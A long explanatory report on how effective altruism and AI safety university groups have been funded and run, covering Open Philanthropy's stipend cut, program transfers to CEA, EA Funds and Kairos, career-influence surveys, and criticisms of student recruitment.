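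Few groups in other fields pay undergraduates for part-time organizing. Open Philanthropy thought that students who were already presenting unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay. It kept paying for food and retreats, which it thought had better benefits relative to their costs. In January 2025 it clarified that graduate students at groups outside EA could still get stipends, because paying them is less unusual and their time is probably worth more. Zabel had weighed appearances differently in 2022, when she generally preferred explaining a good but unconventional choice to giving it up for fear of disapproval.

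Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement. He wrote that if stipends are cost-effective, cutting them to look frugal wastes money. He also thought organizers would now have more to explain, because they would be teaching students about cost-effectiveness while their own funder avoided a cost-effective grant because those students might not understand it. He expected this to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

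One commenter called this circular, because Open Philanthropy had presumably concluded that ending stipends was better once it counted the effect on reputation. Another pointed out that paid organizers could do more work without being worth the extra cost. Groups exist largely to interest newcomers in altruism, so if pay makes organizers less persuasive, the funder gets less of what it is paying for. Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view of cost-effectiveness, though he said its staff had once told him that university groups were much more cost-effective than most of its other grants.

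The commenters were right that newcomers' reactions should be considered. But Open Philanthropy described surveys of organizers it had funded, who couldn't know how many students had stayed away because of the stipends. The surveys also couldn't show how many future organizers would decline to work unpaid. Without those two numbers, it is hard to say whether the cut saved or wasted money.

Several readers were more worried about students who need to earn money. One proposed keeping stipends for organizers with financial need, at no more than the usual campus wage, because otherwise students with family money would find it easier to get the experience that helps people into EA jobs. Weronika, her group's only organizer, commented on the Centre for Effective Altruism's (2024) announcement of its own plans that she would probably have had to take another job if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded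 her. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56 percent of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week. Another guessed that few stipend applicants had applied mainly out of hardship. CEA agreed that the number mattered and said it would look into part-time pay in 2025.

### EA groups return to CEA and AI safety groups go to Kairos

Open Philanthropy handed EA university groups back to CEA when it ended the undergraduate stipends. Its team was making grants in more areas than in 2022 and wanted to pass on small grants that took a lot of work. Good Ventures also wanted to focus on fewer strategies, although it was not withdrawing from EA university groups. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew more about what was happening on campuses. Open Philanthropy described itself as an "okay home" for the program but said it wasn't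 set up to be an excellent one. EAIF had given up the same groups in 2022 because it thought Open Philanthropy could give them closer attention.

The transfer also changed how groups could spend their money. Open Philanthropy had given flexible grants for expenses, while CEA sets amounts for particular items. CEA had taken over paying the two full-time EA university organizers the previous summer. It did not immediately replace the part-time stipends, partly because it lacked the staff to run them and partly because it saw the same drawbacks in them.

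Open Philanthropy kept AI safety groups for another seven months because it had no clear candidate to take them over. In July 2025 it closed its university program and passed most of these groups to Kairos, which already supported their organizers. Open Philanthropy thought organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. As with the earlier changes, it said its view of the groups' value was the same.

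### Community Building Grants move to EA Funds

The groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had kept the Community Building Grants (CBG) program through all these exchanges, but in 2026 it began handing the assessment of grants to EA Funds. CEA wanted to concentrate on programs it could expand by repeating the same model in many places, as it had with its EAGx conferences, and CBG didn't fit. CEA had also concluded that most of the program's impact came from the money. It wound down regular check-ins and left grantees to run their own coordination calls and Slack space.

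CEA expected this to do some harm. Some grantees had asked for more guidance, and strong organizers might be harder to recruit or keep without it. Grantees would also talk less with their funders, so good ideas might go unfunded because of misunderstandings. Coefficient Giving's money for CBG will stay separate from EAIF's, and CEA didn't expect the bar for grants to change in the foreseeable future.

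The search for a joint head of EAIF and CBG has taken longer than planned. EA Funds first set a deadline of 22 April 2026, but the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2026) was still inviting applications in the summer, with a US base salary of $143,123. CEA does not appear to have named anyone by early December. It had completed or nearly completed the year's CBG assessments before the handover. It expected to settle the long-term structure in late 2026 or early 2027, so the move is probably unfinished.

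### What groups can apply for now

A city or national EA group can ask EAIF to pay an organizer and CEA for a Group Support Grant to cover expenses. CBG is closed to new applicants. All three programs now belong to CEA, so a city group has less chance of a second opinion than in 2021. EA Funds says part of EAIF's value is in funding work that CEA wouldn't prioritize itself, and the new head will have to decide how much of that work to fund.

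An EA university group can also get a Group Support Grant. Someone who wants to run a group full-time can contact CEA's university groups team, which had no formal application process for full-time organizers when it took over this work in 2024. Part-time organizers lost their main source of pay when Open Philanthropy's program ended. EAIF may still consider projects across several universities, as it did after 2022, if they fit its later principles-first policy.

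Group Support Grants have no fixed maximum. In January 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism said they usually ranged from $2,000 to $8,000 a year and that most lasted six to twelve months. They can also pay for software and advertising. After an organizer passes the interview, the group submits a budget, completes a due diligence questionnaire and signs a grant agreement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) resumed payments that August after a two-month pause and abolished its separate rapid grants, which had saved little time. It encouraged EA groups of every size to apply and thought too few had done so. Groups already receiving Community Building Grants are ineligible, as are groups in Russia, Iran and mainland China.

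CEA's January 2025 guide also excluded AI safety groups from these grants. University AI safety groups can apply to Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship instead, as EAIF is unlikely to fund them under its principles-first policy.

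## How groups led people into AI safety work

### From a reading group to a job

Around 2022, a student heading for AI safety work often started with a group's introductory fellowship, where AI was one subject among several. A reading course on AI safety might follow, then a retreat or conference, then a research program or internship, and then a job. Many people skipped steps or took them in another order. EAIF paid for something at every step except the job, though most of its university grants were for running EA groups in general.

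The reading course was often AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The EA group in Cambridge, England, had set up the course before EAIF made its large grant to the group in late 2021. According to Daniel and colleagues, Shlegeris gave the course as one reason for the grant. The grant paid facilitators and may have helped to run the course.

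Other groups used the same curriculum. Georgia Tech's new EA group offered it in spring 2022, along with its introductory fellowship and a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. Haverford's EA group planned an AI seminar for the semester that EAIF funded.

Retreats and workshops introduced students to people outside their university. The Global Challenges Project, which EAIF had backed since 2021, later ran three-day workshops with expenses paid. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they met AI safety organizers at one of these workshops in May 2024. They then founded a group at the University of British Columbia. Few people in Vancouver work on AI safety, and for some of the founders, organizing was the first step toward conferences and fellowships elsewhere.

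In 2023 EAIF also paid for a small machine learning bootcamp in Oxford for people already doing AI safety research, and it supported a few individuals while they tried to move into the field. That September it gave $25,866 to pay staff of EA Hungary and BudAI for six months to help students pursue high-impact careers. In its description of the grant, EAIF didn't say how many of those careers were meant to be in AI safety.

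Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, collected accounts from people who had entered the field fairly recently. Three of them took something like the full route:

- Ryan Kidd helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland during a physics PhD. His interests moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and joined the pilot of MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. He then sent an organizer a document on how he would improve MATS, and he now directs it. He ranked the EA group first among his influences.
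- Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group and made most of his close friends there. He met Shlegeris at a retreat, entered MATS at Redwood Research, which Shlegeris heads, and stayed on as an employee. He thinks that talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub probably made the difference.
- Catherine Brewer helped with programs at Oxford's EA group and argued about AI safety with friends from the group. Two summer fellowships led to a job at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

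Knowing those people in Oxford led Brewer to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, by Brewer's own guess, and also led to the first summer fellowship. Kaufman thought being around people who planned AI safety careers was "probably necessary" for him to consider one. None of the three accounts mentions EAIF, and Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked them.

### How much credit the groups get

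Open Philanthropy tried to measure these influences with a survey in autumn 2020. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it had at most 217 respondents, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. Open Philanthropy or its advisers had invited only people who seemed likely to have especially valuable careers. Respondents said how much each of 34 organizations, works and communities had helped or hindered them. Rose converted the answers to points, with "helped" worth 3 and "slightly hindered" worth -1, and calculated each influence's share. A second version gave some respondents more weight.

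Bergal and Zabel reported that EA groups got 6 to 7 percent of the credit given to all EA-related sources, and that two thirds to three quarters of this went to student groups. Student groups therefore got about 4 to 5 percent of the credit. Zabel was probably using Rose's points. If so, this share compares well with those of other influences, since none got more than 10 percent of the points and an equal split among all 34 would have given each about 3 percent.

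Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received most of the credit given to university groups. According to Rose, they had 44 percent of the points for groups of every kind, or 53 percent in the weighted version. All university groups together had 64 percent, or 76 percent weighted. University groups elsewhere therefore had 20 to 23 percent of the points for groups, or between 1 and 2 percent of the credit given to EA-related sources. Most of the university groups that EAIF funded in late 2021 were outside these four universities.

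That figure is not a fair measure of EAIF's grants. The survey closed months before EAIF became a main funder of student organizers, and most of the influences it recorded were from 2015 to 2018, when many of the groups were new or didn't exist. It also covered all kinds of longtermist work, not only AI safety. Respondents answered from memory, and Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the things they were asked about, could see who gave each answer.

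Almost everybody in the sample had stayed in AI safety. A student who tried it and gave up, or who found the first meeting off-putting, would not have been invited to take part. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some of them said that organizing had drawn them further in, so funding an organizer may also help that person become an AI safety researcher.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey is closer to EAIF's main period, since it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal reports that 82 of 329 respondents (25 percent) named a university group among the four most important influences on their careers. That was the most common answer in her table. 80,000 Hours came second with 66, and the EA Global and EAGx conferences had 38.

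The 25 percent is a share of people, while the 4 to 5 percent is a share of credit. If all 329 people had given four answers, university groups would have made up about 6 percent of the answers, so the two surveys' results are closer than they look. Only seven people named the Global Challenges Project and only five named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, but people who took the course through a student group may have named the group instead.

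This sample included staff at AI companies and at AI policy and safety organizations, but the question was still about catastrophic risks in general. The 82 answers aren't divided between EA groups and AI safety groups. Bergal also warns that her team found some respondents through the kinds of organizations it was evaluating, and that knowing who was asking may have influenced the answers.

A better test would follow everyone who joined a group, including those who did nothing afterwards. CEA came closer to this when it surveyed 145 members of groups supported by ten of its large grants from 2019. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* classified 86 of them as having taken significant action with a good understanding of EA ideas, and rated the group's effect as weak in 64 of those cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. By this rating, groups had a moderate or strong effect on about 15 percent of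 the members surveyed, but that includes action on any cause, and CEA was grading its own grants. Zach and Oscar reported that participation in CEA's programs grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 and that CEA had revived several university groups, including Stanford's. They didn't say how many participants went into AI safety.

### Groups about AI itself

Zabel suspected that EA groups were an indirect way of recruiting people to work on AI. Most people doing longtermist work had come to it through EA's philosophical arguments, so those arguments felt natural to them and they knew how to repeat them. Bergal and Zabel doubted that someone convinced by the evidence about AI, without having encountered EA, would recruit others by first teaching them a philosophy of doing good. Such a person would probably just talk about AI to the people most likely to be interested.

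Most people already think it would be terrible if humans went extinct or if something indifferent to human values gained permanent power. Zabel thought they could want to prevent these outcomes with "no fancy philosophy needed". Animal welfare and global health had both attracted many valuable people who weren't committed effective altruists. She also thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew and loved the subject, so a wider choice of subjects should produce more strong groups. EA's association with donations and cost-effectiveness could also confuse students who were mainly interested in AI.

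Kuhan, an organizer who had spent a year on AI safety field-building, thought experience supported her view. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) reports that at universities with both kinds of group, such as Harvard and MIT, the AI safety groups had higher engagement and attracted more people with relevant skills. Kuhan calls this experimental data, but nobody assigned students or organizers to the groups at random. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would also have helped any AI group attract students.

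The argument for broad groups is that a student who hasn't yet chosen a problem can compare several. Kidd started with climate change, and he credits his EA group with introducing him to a framework for comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A club about AI might never have attracted him. Another student could take the same course and choose to work on pandemics or farm animals, which is a good result if that is where the student can do the most good. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, a companion to Kuhan's post for EA organizers, describes both kinds of group as plausibly very valuable and expresses confusion about which to choose.

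Students have increasingly gone straight into AI safety. Bergal thinks many more people came to it through EA before 2023 than do now. Gabriel Mukobi, who came that way, cared mainly about animal welfare when he joined Stanford's EA club. In 2022 he helped start a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. Tiku (2023) reported in the Washington Post article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* that about 100 students had completed Stanford AI Alignment's discussion courses and that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses. Georgia Tech now has a group too, the AI Safety Initiative, whose *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* gives advice to other groups.

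### The Pathfinder Fellowship

CEA at first supported AI safety groups through its own staff and planned to incubate an independent project to give them non-monetary support. Kairos, which started in mid-2024, took on this kind of work. A year later, it combined its mentoring program with the funding it had taken over from Open Philanthropy to form the Pathfinder Fellowship.

Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship is for students who organize groups on technical AI safety or AI policy. Kairos gives each group an initial $500, and more once the fellow has drafted a budget with a mentor's help. A group without its own legal entity gets a payment card with a spending cap through a partner nonprofit, so the organizer doesn't have to receive the money in a personal bank account. Kairos also offers fellows workshops and career advice. According to its *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, many mentors have worked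 at organizations such as Redwood and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Experienced organizers can apply for money without the mentoring.

The program has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. In mid-2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years. It planned to pay regional organizers to serve several groups each, and to set up residencies where organizers could learn from one another, much as EAIF's grantees did in Oxford in 2021. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops.

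Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after participating in its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff checked each one by hand. But the 80 include people from SPAR, Kairos's much larger research mentoring program, and Kairos doesn't say how many came through Pathfinder or how many people participated in total. It believes its programs were the main cause in a large fraction of cases, partly because many of these people hadn't taken part in any other AI safety program, though some would presumably have entered the field another way.

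Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now start having an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. For Pathfinder, "most promising" might mean the top 30 percent, so a typical fellow probably takes longer. The time has shortened partly because more people are taking large risks to get into the field, including dropping out of university. Kairos sees this as a sign of urgency, but it could be a serious loss for a student who drops out and doesn't find a job.

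A reader of Bergal's post doubted that recruiting beginners still made sense, guessing that perhaps half of the people starting AI safety work in the next year would never become as good at research as AI systems. Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes from its research. Kairos now thinks capable generalists are scarcer than researchers. A different reader asked whether people should prioritize direct work over recruitment if advanced AI may arrive soon. One answer was that some university students were doing useful work within a year, which is soon enough even if AI advances very quickly.

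Research training also has more applicants than places. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500. If the people accepted would have been nearly as good without a student group's recruits, the group has mostly added applicants. A group is more useful if it finds people who are much better than the next applicant, or who go on to create places for others, as Kidd did at MATS.

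In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its priority list of places to find founders includes Williams, Swarthmore and the University of Southern California, where EAIF paid for EA groups in 2021. New York University is also on the list, although Tiku had named it as having an AI safety group three years earlier. Either that group has closed or the Initiative missed it.

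### Objections to recruiting students

Some critics think organizers have decided what students should conclude before meeting them. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) criticizes organizers who introduced EA from prepared scripts and kept records of conversations without asking. One organizer admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

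The essay's deeper worry is that groups will lose the people who question their arguments. It describes two imaginary students at their first session. Alice disputes an assumption, and the facilitators thank her and carry on as before. Bob wants a purpose in life and finds the arguments persuasive, though he isn't sure how he would tell if they were wrong. An organizer who wants more highly engaged members will spend time on Bob, and Alice will leave. After a few years of this, the movement will have too few people who are good at finding flaws in arguments, a skill it needs to work out which problems matter most. Organizers may not notice, because people who leave rarely explain why.

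The same essay accepts that concentrating on committed people makes more sense for AI safety, where one person doing the work may be worth more than a hundred researchers who approve of it. A group with AI safety in its name is also open about its conclusion. But this openness doesn't help Alice, and the group's members may hear less about other problems. According to Tiku, Mukobi planned for the Stanford group to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". He wanted to protect the group's reputation, but those professors might have been best able to tell students where the arguments were weak.

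Friendship helped persuade both Kaufman and Brewer, and some former organizers worry about that influence. At a retreat, a newcomer spends several days among confident people who know much more about the subject. Students have little time to look up counterarguments, and only those who doubt that AI is the top priority have to justify their view. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field arouses the same suspicion as someone recruiting for a religion.

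Defenders of retreats answer that students rarely get several days to think about what to do with their lives, and that meeting people who work in the field makes a job there seem possible. They also encourage students to keep friends elsewhere who will argue with them. That advice is sensible, but it leaves students to correct for the pressure themselves. Organizers could ask attendees a few months later for the best argument against what they now believe. Students who had just gone along with the group would find that difficult.

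Organizers themselves may not know the arguments well. *Bad Omens* objects that some people were running groups less than ten months after first hearing of EA, and points out that if a movement doubles every year, half its members have been in it for less than a year. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, told Tiku that online forums had become a kind of peer review that cut out academic experts. CEA's interviewers put counterarguments to prospective organizers, and in 2023 one of the most common reasons for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with ideas they didn't really understand. Pathfinder's mentors may help too, though they come from the same field. Ordinary university courses would give students a more independent check, and in 2023 Stanford was planning one on alignment.

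Critics also object to the spending. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI, and that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said "the conversation is just hijacked", leaving less attention for harms such as racist lending algorithms. In the comments on the *Washington Post* article, an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the total covered eight years of spending on AI, with under 5 percent going to student courses and groups. The employee said the $80,000 was for someone organizing full-time in an expensive city, and that a typical group's budget was about $7,500 for food, books, software and a retreat. The employee also argued that biased algorithms and more extreme dangers both come partly from the difficulty of making AI behave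 as its designers intend.

According to the reply, student spending was less than 5% of half a billion dollars, or $25 million. That is much less than the article suggested, but still a lot for student clubs. The corrected figures also leave out the influence one funder can have by supporting a student who joins a group, gets career advice and trains as a researcher. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and it funds university groups, 80,000 Hours, MATS and CEA. Of the three people whose careers appear above, Kidd runs a program that Coefficient Giving funds and Brewer works there.

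In 2023, Open Philanthropy argued in its defense that too few others were paying attention to the risks from AI. That argument is now harder to make about students. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and that academia is "not hurting for students".
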